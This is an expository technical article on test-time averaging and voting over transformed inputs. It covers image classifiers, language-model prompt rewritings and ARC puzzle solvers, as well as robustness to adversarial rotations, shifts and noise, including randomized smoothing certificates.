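The value of c matters as much as the amount of training computation. For Cohen and Welling's group convolution with the usual number of weights, c is about 4. Compared with averaging over four quarter-turns, K − c is about zero, so no number of queries can offset the computation spent on training. The formula also leaves out waiting time. Averaged passes can run in parallel, so a user with enough hardware can do K times the computation without waiting K times as long.

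A user who can train a second model could avoid averaging on every query through distillation, in which a faster model learns to reproduce the predictions of a slower one. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) describes this as a way to obtain fast models for particular materials from large general ones. Using an orbit average as the teacher is an extrapolation from that practice. Labelling a million unlabelled inputs with 16-pass averages and training on each once would take about 19 million passes, about as many as the student would save over 1.3 million queries. The student would be an ordinary network trained on symmetric targets, so its consistency would still be approximate.

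## When the averaged answer is more accurate and when it is not

Averaging over more copies makes an answer steadier, whether or not the answer is right. Tahmasebi and Weber separate the two effects in a bound on the error rate of a classifier that averages over a random set S of transformations:

error rate ≤ R + P(Δ ≤ t) + (128 / 9t²) · (log(|G|/δ) / |S|) · V

Here R is the error rate of the full average over the group. Δ is the top class's lead, and P(Δ ≤ t) is the share of inputs where that lead is t or less, for any positive t. As before, V is the variance of the class scores over an orbit, but now averaged over inputs. δ is the chance of an unlucky draw of S.

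The last two terms bound how often the sampled average picks a different class from the full average. With the sampling error that Tahmasebi and Weber measured in practice, the third term shrinks to 2V/(|S|t²). This is the earlier bound on changed labels, with t in place of Δ.

Suppose the full average is wrong on 8% of questions, the lead is 0.4 or less on 10%, and V is 0.1. With 16 copies, the three terms are 8%, 10% and 7.8%, so the error rate is at most about 26%. With 64 copies, the third term falls to 2.0%, and the extra copies also justify a smaller t, which shrinks the second term. The 8% stays the same with any number of copies, because averaging removes disagreement among the versions of an input but not mistakes that most of them share.

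### What a vote gains and loses

Let p be the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly. A single pass on a random version is right with probability p. A vote over the whole orbit gives every version the same answer, so it is right on all of them or none. Voting therefore raises expected accuracy on the question by 1 − p if the right answer wins and lowers it by p if a wrong answer wins. It makes no difference on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

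With two possible answers, voting raises accuracy if the model is right on more than half of the versions of an input, and lowers it if the model is right on fewer than half. If the model is right on 60% of versions, a vote over 15 random versions is right about 79% of the time. If it is right on 40%, the vote is right about 21% of the time.

When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes. Suppose a model gives the correct count for 6 of 16 augmented versions of an input, and its other ten answers are split evenly among five wrong counts. The correct count wins with six votes, against two for each wrong count. Averaging therefore helps more when the model's mistakes are scattered across different answers than when they agree.

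### Corrected and corrupted image labels

For years, papers on image classifiers typically reported only the net gain from averaging. Shanmugam and colleagues examined the individual predictions that averaging changed. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, and retrained the last layer of each for Flowers-102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The ImageNet networks had been trained on mirrored and cropped pictures. For each test picture, they averaged the predictions for 30 versions, which combined two orientations (original and mirrored), five crops and three zoom levels of up to 10%.

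Averaging raised accuracy for every network, by one to three percentage points on ImageNet and by less than one on the flowers dataset. It also made some correct predictions wrong. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, ImageNet accuracy rose from 69.4% to 71.0%, but a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed ended up wrong.

Much of the damage came from crops and zooms, which can change what a picture shows. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects with their own labels, but the official label names only one. Crops tend to favour small or off-centre objects, so the averaged prediction can change from "table lamp" to "lamp shade", or from "plate" to "guacamole". Zooming also hides an animal's size, a clue that helps to tell a leatherback turtle from a terrapin. In close-up, an Egyptian cat's fur looks like a tabby's.

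The effect varied by class. Crops helped the networks recognise roses because they kept the texture of the petals. They reduced accuracy on bougainvillea, whose distinguishing white stamen often falls outside the crop. More crops of the same kind would not fix this, since averaging them would make the wrong prediction more consistent.

Shanmugam and colleagues therefore learned how much each copy should count. They took a weighted sum of the class scores from all the copies and adjusted the weights on labelled pictures to reduce the cross-entropy. In one version, each of the 30 copies has a single weight. In the other, each copy has a separate weight for every class, which makes 3,060 weights for the flowers dataset and 30,000 for ImageNet. On a small validation set, the simpler version did better on ImageNet, which had only about 25 labelled pictures per class, and the per-class version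 did better on flowers.

| Data and network | One pass (%) | Plain average (%) | Learned weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 72.4 |
| Flowers-102, MobileNetV2 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 92.6 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 92.0 |

The learned weights improved on the plain average for three of the four flower networks but made almost no difference on ImageNet, where the method learned to ignore the copies with the 10% zoom. Unequal weights do not lose exact invariance here, because crops and zooms do not form a group and equal weights would not provide it either.

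An expanded set of 128 copies, which added changes to brightness, contrast and shape, generally gave smaller gains on ImageNet than the 30 standard copies. On the small photographs of CIFAR-100, a plain average over the expanded set cut accuracy from 74.4% to 73.4%. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the learned weights were zero for 91 of the 128 copies. Using only the prediction made with the most confidence did worse, lowering ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.5% to 72.0%, probably because networks are often confident when they are wrong.

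### Sampling one prompt or rewriting it

Users of language models can also improve accuracy by voting over several sampled answers to one prompt. Averaging over rewritings of the prompt is worth the extra work only if it is more accurate than this voting at the same number of passes.

Samples of one prompt cannot distinguish two models that differ only on its other versions, and Tahmasebi and Weber's theorem quantifies this limitation. Suppose the answer favoured across the orbit is A for one model and B for the other. A procedure that samples only the original prompt chooses A with the same probability, q, for both models, so it chooses B with probability at most 1 − q. If the two models are equally likely, it matches the orbit's answer with probability at most q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, however many answers it samples and however it decides when to stop.

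The theorem concerns the orbit's decision, which need not be correct. A model could be right on the original prompt and wrong on most rewritings, in which case resampling would be the better choice. The experiments measure how often each case occurs.

Tahmasebi and Weber gave four open language models graphs written as lists of edges and asked seven kinds of question, such as how many edges a graph has or whether it contains a cycle. The models reasoned step by step. One method sampled 16 answers to the same prompt, and the other generated one answer to each of 16 rewritings of the prompt, with nodes renamed and edges reordered. Both methods chose the final answer by majority vote. Answers to the rewritings were about as long as answers to the original, so the two methods generated about the same amount of text.

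They also tested a deduction task based on comparisons between people's heights. They rewrote the problems by reordering the statements, switching "A is taller than B" to "B is shorter than A", or doing both. The table shows selected results, in per cent.

| Task and model | One pass | 16 samples of one prompt | 16 rewritings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge count, 24 nodes, Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 81 | 92 |
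| Edge count, 16 nodes, Phi-4-mini | 71 | 89 | 99 |
| Edge count, 16 nodes, Qwen2.5-14B | 63 | 71 | 69 |
| Edges at one node, 16 nodes, Qwen2.5-14B | 83 | 85 | 94 |
| Edges at one node, 24 nodes, Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 40 | 38 |
| Tallest of 11 people, Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 79 | 99 |
| Person at a given rank among 11, Qwen2.5-7B | 21 | 33 | 32 |
| Cycle detection, 8 nodes, Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 69 | 65 |

Much of the improvement on edge counting came from voting, since 16 samples of one prompt nearly doubled the accuracy of a single pass. Rewriting the prompt added another 11 points, with an interval of 4 to 18. In a comparison with larger budgets, 64 samples of one prompt reached 89% and levelled off, while 64 rewritings reached 99.5%. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though, because 16 rewritings scored 100% there but 92% in the first comparison.

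The gain from rewriting over resampling grew as the answers became more sensitive to how the graph was written. With 8 nodes, Qwen2.5-7B changed its edge count across the 16 rewritings on 12% of graphs, and rewriting beat resampling by one point. With 24 nodes, it changed its count on 94% of graphs.

The model gave the correct count on all 16 rewritings for only 6% of those 24-node graphs, and a random rewriting was right 38% of the time. The vote was right for 92% of the graphs. At least one rewriting gave the correct count for 93%, so the vote was nearly as accurate as knowing the best rewriting for each graph in advance.

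An average accuracy of 38% means that at most 76% of the graphs could have more than half of their rewritings answered correctly, so a vote that required an outright majority could not reach 92%. The sampled answers in the vote may have been somewhat more accurate than the single most likely answers behind the 38%. Even so, the most plausible explanation is that the wrong counts differed from one another, so the right count often won with less than half the votes.

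Rewriting was significantly better than resampling in 24 of the 98 combinations of model, task and graph size, and significantly worse in 3. In 60 of the 98, the model changed its answer on more than half of the graphs and a single pass was more than 40% accurate. Those 60 included 20 of the 24 significant gains, and rewriting gained 2.1 points on average there. It gained nothing on average in the other 38. A typical user can therefore expect a much smaller gain than the one on edge counting.

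On the deduction questions, rewriting was significantly better in 13 of 27 comparisons and significantly worse in none. With 11 people and both kinds of rewriting, it raised accuracy on who was tallest from 79% to 99%. It did not help on who was at a given rank, where the votes with and without it were both right on only about a third of the questions.

At least one reordering of the options changed the answer on 26% of 500 four-option science questions. A vote over 16 orderings, with each letter matched back to its option, scored 94.6%, against 91.8% for a single pass on the original order. The gain over a vote on the original order was 2.6 points, with an interval of 0.8 to 4.6. That comparison is less clean than the graph comparisons because only three answers per ordering were available for voting. Reordering the examples in a prompt for classifying film reviews changed the answer on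 only 6% to 8% of reviews, and voting changed accuracy by less than half a point.

### Mistakes that the whole orbit shares

Counting the edges at one node and detecting cycles gave different results from counting all the edges. On these tasks, Qwen2.5-7B was right on at least one rewriting for 88% to 97% of 24-node graphs, but the majority vote was no more accurate than the answer to a randomly chosen rewriting. The high figure is less impressive for a yes-or-no question like cycle detection, because 16 attempts will usually include both answers. The majority was often wrong, and a user has no way of knowing which rewriting to trust.

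Averaging failed most clearly on cycle detection in 8-node graphs, half of which contained a cycle. A single pass of Qwen2.5-7B scored 76%, a vote over 16 samples of one prompt scored 69%, and a vote over 16 rewritings scored 65%. The model tended to answer "yes" on graphs without a cycle, however the graph was written, and voting made that wrong answer more consistent.

Part of the drop from 76% was probably luck in the single-pass score. On graphs without a cycle, the model answered "yes" 48% of the time in single passes but 62% of the time across all the rewritings. The 76% implies that the model was right on essentially every graph with a cycle. If so, a typical rewriting would have scored about 69%, only about four points above the vote. Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-14B also did significantly worse with rewriting than with resampling on this task. All three significant losses among the 98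 comparisons were on this task, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Changing the prompt's format can affect accuracy more than averaging within one format. For 16-node graphs written as edge lists, Qwen2.5-7B counted the edges at a node correctly 59% of the time in a single pass and 56% with a vote over 16 rewritings. When the prompt listed each node's neighbours instead, a single pass scored 95% and the vote 100%. Neighbour lists lowered accuracy at counting the edges in the whole graph, since they name every edge twice. A single pass fell from 81% with edge lists to 15% with neighbour lists, and the vote scored 9%. The rewritings only renamed nodes and reordered edges, so adding more of them could not have given the model a better format.

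Training can leave a model with errors that averaging corrects, as Tahmasebi and Weber's small edge-counting transformers show. The transformer trained on graphs written in only one way was perfect in that format but only 85% accurate on a random rewriting. It gave different answers across 16 rewritings for 72% of test graphs, and it needed averaging over all 16 to reach 99.5% accuracy.

Averaging did not help the model trained on random rewritings. Randomly rewriting only 10% of the training examples was enough to make a third model just as consistent, though these results come from one easy task and two runs per version. With every kind of training, some runs reached 100% accuracy at counting the edges at one node, while others stalled near 55%.

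### Rewordings, typos and altered images

Most questions have no exact group of rewritings, so users have to rely on a model to reword them. Tahmasebi and Weber used Phi-4-mini to reword their graph descriptions and discarded any rewordings that no longer matched the original graph. On edge counting with 12 nodes, a vote over the remaining rewordings beat resampling by 9.8 points. With 24 nodes, the average over the rewordings was right on 87% of graphs, compared with 100% for exact rewritings of the same graphs.

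When Qwen2.5-7B reworded the prompts itself, many of its versions were near duplicates, and a vote over them gained only 0.7 points on edge counting. The filter also used the true list of edges, which someone using an ordinary prompt would not have.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, tested looser changes with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They used 400 questions from each of six ordinary benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, film reviews and questions about images. The model answered several paraphrases of each question, several copies with random typos, or the same question several times. The researchers took a majority vote over two, four or six answers, using separate questions to choose the number for each method and benchmark.

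| What varies | Average gain over one answer (points) | 95% interval | Questions with a split vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of the question | 1.8 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 27.4 |
| Random typos | 1.2 | 0.3 to 2.2 | 37.8 |
| Nothing, only resampling | 0.9 | 0.0 to 1.8 | 22.8 |

Resampling the same question gave about half of the gain from paraphrasing it. Typos produced the most disagreement but helped less than paraphrases. Disagreement is useful only if the versions still ask the same question. On the mathematics problems, typos split the vote on 38% of questions and paraphrases on 8%, perhaps because one wrong character can change a number or a symbol.

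Kozodoi and colleagues give an example in which rewording a question changes how the model interprets it. An economics question consisted only of the words "Tariffs and quotas" and four possible endings, and the model wrongly chose the one in which they raise the amount of the product sold domestically. It answered correctly on the two of four paraphrases that asked explicitly about domestic sales. The example is a weak illustration of voting, however, because the answers in the text give three votes for the wrong option and two for the right one, although the paper's tally reports the reverse.

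For questions about images, Kozodoi and colleagues also rotated the picture by up to 3 degrees and slightly changed its brightness and contrast. On this benchmark, a single answer was right 66.1% of the time. Voting over altered images raised this to 67.6%, and voting over paraphrases raised it to 68.1%, but altering the text and the image together lowered it to 65.1%. They conclude that the two changes together added more noise than voting could remove. With about 400 questions, though, the drop is only about four questions, so it is weak evidence that combining the changes hurts accuracy.

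The gains were smaller for better models. On the multilingual knowledge benchmark, paraphrasing added 2.75 points for Haiku, 2.0 for the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet and only 0.25 for Opus, the largest of the three. Typos reduced Opus's accuracy from 88.25% to 87.0%. Haiku with paraphrases scored 82.5%, below the 85.5% Sonnet scored with a single answer. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend paraphrasing mainly when a stronger model is unavailable or too expensive.

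### Puzzle solvers that vote over a thousand copies

Small puzzle-solving networks rely much more heavily on voting. ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid and get every cell right. Rotating or mirroring all the grids, or swapping their colours consistently, leaves the rule essentially unchanged. Combining the eight rotations and reflections with every reordering of the ten colours gives 8 × 10!, or about 29 million, versions of each puzzle.

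The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters and refines its answer by applying the same small network repeatedly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it reaches 45% accuracy on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. That figure comes from a vote over transformed copies of each test grid. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes the procedure, which makes about 880 copies, runs the model once on each and reverses the transformations on the answers. It then ranks the distinct answers by number of votes, breaking ties by average confidence. Pass@1 counts a puzzle as solved if the top answer is right, and pass@2, the official measure, counts it if either of the top two is.

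Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, measured how much the vote contributes by running a released version of TRM on the benchmark's 400 public evaluation puzzles. A single pass on the original version of each puzzle solved 29.25% of them. A vote over 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle solved 40.00%, a net gain of 43 puzzles. With voting, the score was already 38.25% after the network's first round of refinement, so the vote contributed several times as much as the later rounds.

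Voting works well on these grids because they can be wrong in so many ways. If the network misplaces a few cells, it will often misplace different ones on each copy, so the correct grid can win with only a minority of the votes. But a network that got the rule wrong would produce the same wrong grid repeatedly, and voting would not correct the error.

TRM is small enough to make this many passes practical. It took about 32 milliseconds per copy on one high-end graphics processor, so running 1,000 copies one after another would take about 32 seconds. Roye-Azar and colleagues' comparison model, a language model with 8 billion parameters, took about 4.2 seconds per answer, so the same vote would take about 70 minutes.

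Scores for newer recursive models already include such votes. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained several of these models with the same data and evaluation. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is TRM's larger predecessor, and the Universal Reasoning Model (URM) is a later variant.

| Model | Single pass (%) | Vote, one guess (%) | Vote, two guesses (%) |
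|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, released version | 29.25 | 40.00 | |
| HRM, retrained | | 32.0 | 40.3 |
| TRM, retrained | | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| URM, retrained | | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model | | 53.0 | 59.5 |

The second guess also adds between 3.5 and 8.3 points in the table, so TRM's familiar 45% depends on both the vote and the extra guess. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) introduces a network that can sample different lines of reasoning on the same input. On Sudoku, a vote over 20 samples raised the network's accuracy from 86.6% to 96.1%. The paper did not add this sampling on ARC-AGI-1 because the standard score already combines answers to 1,000 transformed copies.

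An earlier study, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, found that voting mattered less. It varied the number of transformed copies used in training and in the vote. Using 300 copies came close to the best score, and 30 came within 4% of it. Reducing the vote hurt accuracy less when the model had trained on more copies, so ARC Prize concluded that transformed copies matter more in training than at inference. The two findings are compatible if most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen votes, as the 1/√|S| law would suggest. Reducing 1,000 copies to 300 would then lower accuracy only slightly, while reducing them to one would lower it a lot. The studies also used different models.

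These networks are a special case of averaging at inference, because they learn each puzzle during training. At inference, HRM receives the test grid and a code that identifies the puzzle and the transformation. The example pairs are used only in training, so HRM can vote only over transformations it was trained on. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced TRM's puzzle codes with blank or random ones, its voted accuracy fell from 40% to zero. Since HRM learns a separate code for each transformed copy, its vote resembles an ensemble of separately trained solvers.

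Building part of the symmetry into the network removes the need for most of the copies. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a network whose layers treat all colours alike, so that swapping the colours of a puzzle swaps them in the answer. It needs only the eight rotations and reflections of each puzzle, not the many recoloured copies that HRM and TRM use. It scored higher than HRM and about the same as TRM, although the comparison uses published scores for HRM and TRM rather than new runs under identical conditions.

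## Averaging against worst-case rotations, shifts and noise

If a classifier labels 99% of a photograph's rotated copies correctly, a random rotation will cause an error only 1% of the time, but an attacker who can try every angle will always find one. Worst-case accuracy therefore counts a photograph as correct only if the model labels every allowed version correctly.

An exact average over a finite group gives every version of a photograph under that group the same label, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing among them. This protection does not cover other changes. For example, a 7-degree rotation or a little noise gives the picture a different orbit under the four quarter-turns, so its average may differ from the original's.

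Networks with built-in symmetry have the same limit. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested networks against an attacker who could shift images by up to six pixels in each direction, with pixels pushed off one edge wrapping around to the opposite edge. Two ordinary vision transformers lost 25% and 14% of their accuracy. An earlier design with exact invariance to whole-pixel shifts lost nothing to those shifts and a little when the attacker could also use half-pixel shifts. According to the paper, it would probably lose more under shifts by arbitrary fractions of a pixel. The paper's own networks, designed for fractional shifts, lost 2% or less.

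### Searching every rotation and shift

Most early work on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, made tiny changes to individual pixels. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used only rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size. They tested every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, for a total of 775 versions of each picture. The table gives the accuracy of standard networks in per cent.

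| Data | Untouched pictures | One random version | Worst version on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |

When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that nothing left the picture, accuracy on the grid was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. Objects being pushed out of the frame therefore do not explain the drop.

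Measured worst-case accuracy also depends on the search method. Attackers who change pixels usually follow the gradient, the direction in which the model's loss rises fastest. For rotations and shifts, this left the CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy, while taking the worst of ten random versions left it with 20.1%. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and a gradient search tends to stop at one of them. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tested camera rotations that imitate an aircraft in turbulence. Its gradient attack did no better than random search, and a method that searched the whole range found worse cases. A model's resistance to a gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that it handles rotations.

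Ordinary augmentation with random rotations and shifts raised accuracy on the grid to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues then tried worst-of-ten training, which runs the network on ten random versions of a picture at each step and updates the weights using only the version with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as standard training. It raised accuracy on the grid to 97.3%, 69.2% and 52.8% on the three datasets, and ImageNet accuracy on untouched pictures stayed at 76.1%. Training against tiny pixel changes did not help, leaving the CIFAR-10 network at 6.0% on the grid.

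### A vote that moves with the attack

Engstrom and colleagues also tested a majority vote over random copies of the input image, each rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%. These changes are applied to the image the attacker submits, so if the attacker has rotated it by 30 degrees, the copies are rotated by 15 to 45 degrees in total, and some fall outside the attacker's range. Rotations of up to 15 degrees are not closed under composition, so the proof of exact symmetry does not apply.

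The table compares a single pass with the vote, in per cent. For each dataset, the networks in the second and third rows trained on rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to about 13%, a wider range than the attack uses.

| Data and training | Untouched, one pass | Untouched, vote | Attacked, one pass | Attacked, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 98.7 | 26.0 | 18.8 |
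| MNIST, random copies | 99.3 | 99.3 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| MNIST, worst of ten | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.9 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 80.4 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random copies | 88.8 | 92.5 | 61.7 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.0 | 93.4 | 71.2 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 73.2 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| ImageNet, random copies | 66.2 | 71.5 | 33.9 | 47.0 |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 74.6 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 56.2 |

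On CIFAR-10, the vote removed only 5% of the standard network's errors under attack, compared with 36% of the worst-of-ten network's. It also lowered the standard network's accuracy on unmodified images by 12 percentage points.

Suppose a network classifies a picture by majority vote over 31 copies, one for each whole-degree rotation within 15 degrees of the submitted picture. If the network fails at every angle beyond 20 degrees, an attacker can defeat the vote by rotating the picture 30 degrees. The copies then run from 15 to 45 degrees, and the network gets 25 of the 31 wrong. A better-trained network might fail at only five scattered angles in that range. It would be wrong on a single pass at any of those five, but the vote would be right by 26 to 5. Voting corrects isolated failures, so it works best when training has already removed the wide bands of failure.

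The pattern is less clear on ImageNet, where the vote added more to the standard network's accuracy under attack (8.8 points) than to the worst-of-ten network's (6.0). Networks trained on random copies gained the most on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their training covered nearly the whole range of angles in the vote, but they still failed on many individual versions.

### Averaging with a certificate

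Engstrom's vote gives no guarantee for any particular picture. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over copies of the picture with random noise added, and it comes with a proof of how much the pixels can change without changing the result. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) define a smoothed classifier that returns the class the base model is most likely to choose when every pixel receives independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

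Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change to the picture whose length is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. A change of length 0.64 could alter each of 100 pixels by about 16 brightness levels out of 255.

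The proof starts from the fact that changing a picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, much as rotating a picture moves Engstrom's range of angles. Cohen and colleagues show that the base model most affected by this move has a flat class boundary at right angles to the change. For a change of length d, that model's probability for the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers the probability from 90% to 61%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. No other base model with the same p_A does worse, so the vote cannot change within a radius of 0.64.

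The theorem holds for any base model, but the certificate covers only the averaged predictor, not a single pass through the base model. The base model still has to classify noisy images well, because otherwise p_A is small and so is the radius. Ordinary training doesn't include such heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy copies of the images.

On ImageNet, they chose the best noise level for each radius and obtained these results, in per cent.

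| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

A standard network of the same design reaches about 76% accuracy without an attack, so protecting against larger changes lowers accuracy considerably.

Certifying a radius also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates a lower limit from random samples, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet. Predicting a label without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the procedure declined to answer on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close.

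### Certificates in degrees

A small rotation moves edges across many pixels, so the pixel change it causes is usually much larger than any radius in the table. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, draw random angles instead of random pixel noise, and the same formula then gives a radius in degrees. If the angles have a standard deviation of 30 degrees and the top class wins 90% of the vote in a two-class task, the radius is 30 × 1.28, or about 38 degrees.

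This works only if rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives exactly the same result as rotating it by 30, but interpolation makes the two results slightly different. Fischer and colleagues treat the difference as a small pixel change and bound its size. They then run Cohen's noise procedure on each rotated copy, so that the interpolation error cannot change the answer for that copy. On CIFAR-10, 200 angles with 15,000 noisy copies each required 3 million passes, which took about six minutes per picture.

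| Data | Base model, one pass (%) | Certified up to 10° (%) | Certified up to 30° (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98 | 88 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56 | 30 | 25 |
| Ten-class version of ImageNet | 78 | 62 | 50 |
| ImageNet | 38 | 12 | 6 |

Calculating the largest interpolation error took too much computation for large images, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error among ten random rotations for their ImageNet certificates. They note that these certificates formally hold only against random attacks. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) proved a limit on the error between sampled angles, and reached 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees. They also certified robustness to changes such as brightness and contrast. Random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

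A defender who receives an attacked picture never sees the original. For pixel noise this is not a problem, because if the model's prediction is constant within some distance of the received picture, and the original is within that distance, both get the same label. Interpolation breaks this argument for rotations, since rotating the received picture back does not restore the original. Fischer and colleagues therefore needed a limit on the interpolation error that also covers the unseen original. Using this limit, they certified that 91 of 100 adversarially rotated MNIST digits got the same correct label as their originals.

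*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) derives certificates for smoothed models that are also exactly invariant to shifts or rotations in two or three dimensions.

### Random defences and informed attackers

Many defences run a model on randomly transformed copies of an input and pool the answers, without a certificate of robustness. They have often looked much stronger than they were because their designers tested them with attacks that did not account for the randomness. When a defence draws new copies for every query, the attacker's search gets a noisy signal and may fail for that reason alone. An attacker who accounts for the randomness can still find the model's underlying weaknesses.

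Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tuned a defence that averaged a network's class probabilities over random combinations of blurs, colour changes, geometric changes and other transformations, making it as strong as they could. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the defended network was 89% accurate without an attack and 71% accurate under the usual test for random defences, but only 6% accurate under a stronger attack.

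A later defence combined noisy copies of each picture at several resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. The first version of their report had a bug, found by one of the defence's designers, that allowed changes ten times larger than the permitted limit, but the corrected figures still support the criticism.

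A transformation that the model already handles well gives little protection against other kinds of change. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) prove this for a simple task in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. Each input is one number, drawn from a normal distribution centred on 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The undefended classifier uses only the input's sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 before classifying, and the attacker can move the input by a fixed amount. The table gives results from their formulas, in per cent, for a move of 0.5 and random numbers with a standard deviation of 1.

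| Classifier | Right before the attack | Right before and after | Share that survives the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Random number added | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Random number added, classifier retrained | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

The defence gets fewer inputs right both before and after the attack, and it appears to help only when judged by the share of correct answers that survive. Retraining and voting recover the lost accuracy, but the resulting classifier is exactly as robust as the undefended one. This is consistent with Cohen and colleagues, who show that smoothing a linear classifier leaves its decisions unchanged. In that case, smoothing can certify the classifier's existing robustness but not increase it.

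Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off on real pictures. Fine-tuning a network on a defence's own random transformations restored the network's accuracy but left the defence nearly ineffective against pixel attacks. *SmoothShift* (2026), which defends image question-answering models by applying wrap-around shifts to attacked pictures, offers a possible example. Small shifts helped substantially, but the benefit dropped sharply at 14 and 28 pixels, one and two times the width of the patches the model cuts its input into. These shifts leave the contents of each patch intact, which may be why the attack survives them. SmoothShift's tests covered only attackers unaware of the defence.

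Randomness can also help an attacker who keeps trying. If a vote over fresh random copies gives the wrong label 1% of the time, 100 independent tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong label. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness in defences whenever possible. Changing how predictions are pooled does not seem to help. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compared three ways of pooling predictions from random views and found that all three did about equally badly against an attacker who knew the defence.

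These failures do not affect a valid smoothing certificate, since the proof covers every change within the radius, whatever the attacker knows. The earlier results from Fischer and colleagues' uncertified vote deserve more caution. Voting over 1,000 random rotations raised a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 26% to 85%, a far better result than Engstrom's. But Fischer and colleagues tested the single pass and the vote on the same attacked pictures, apparently chosen to fool the base model, and their attack used only rotations, whereas Engstrom's combined rotations with shifts.

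### Spatial robustness in 2025 and 2026

Larger models and far more training data have not made vision models reliably robust to spatial changes. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a review of large general-purpose vision models, describes robustness as a persistent challenge and finds that researchers test defences against a narrow range of attacks. It recommends also testing them against spatial distortions.

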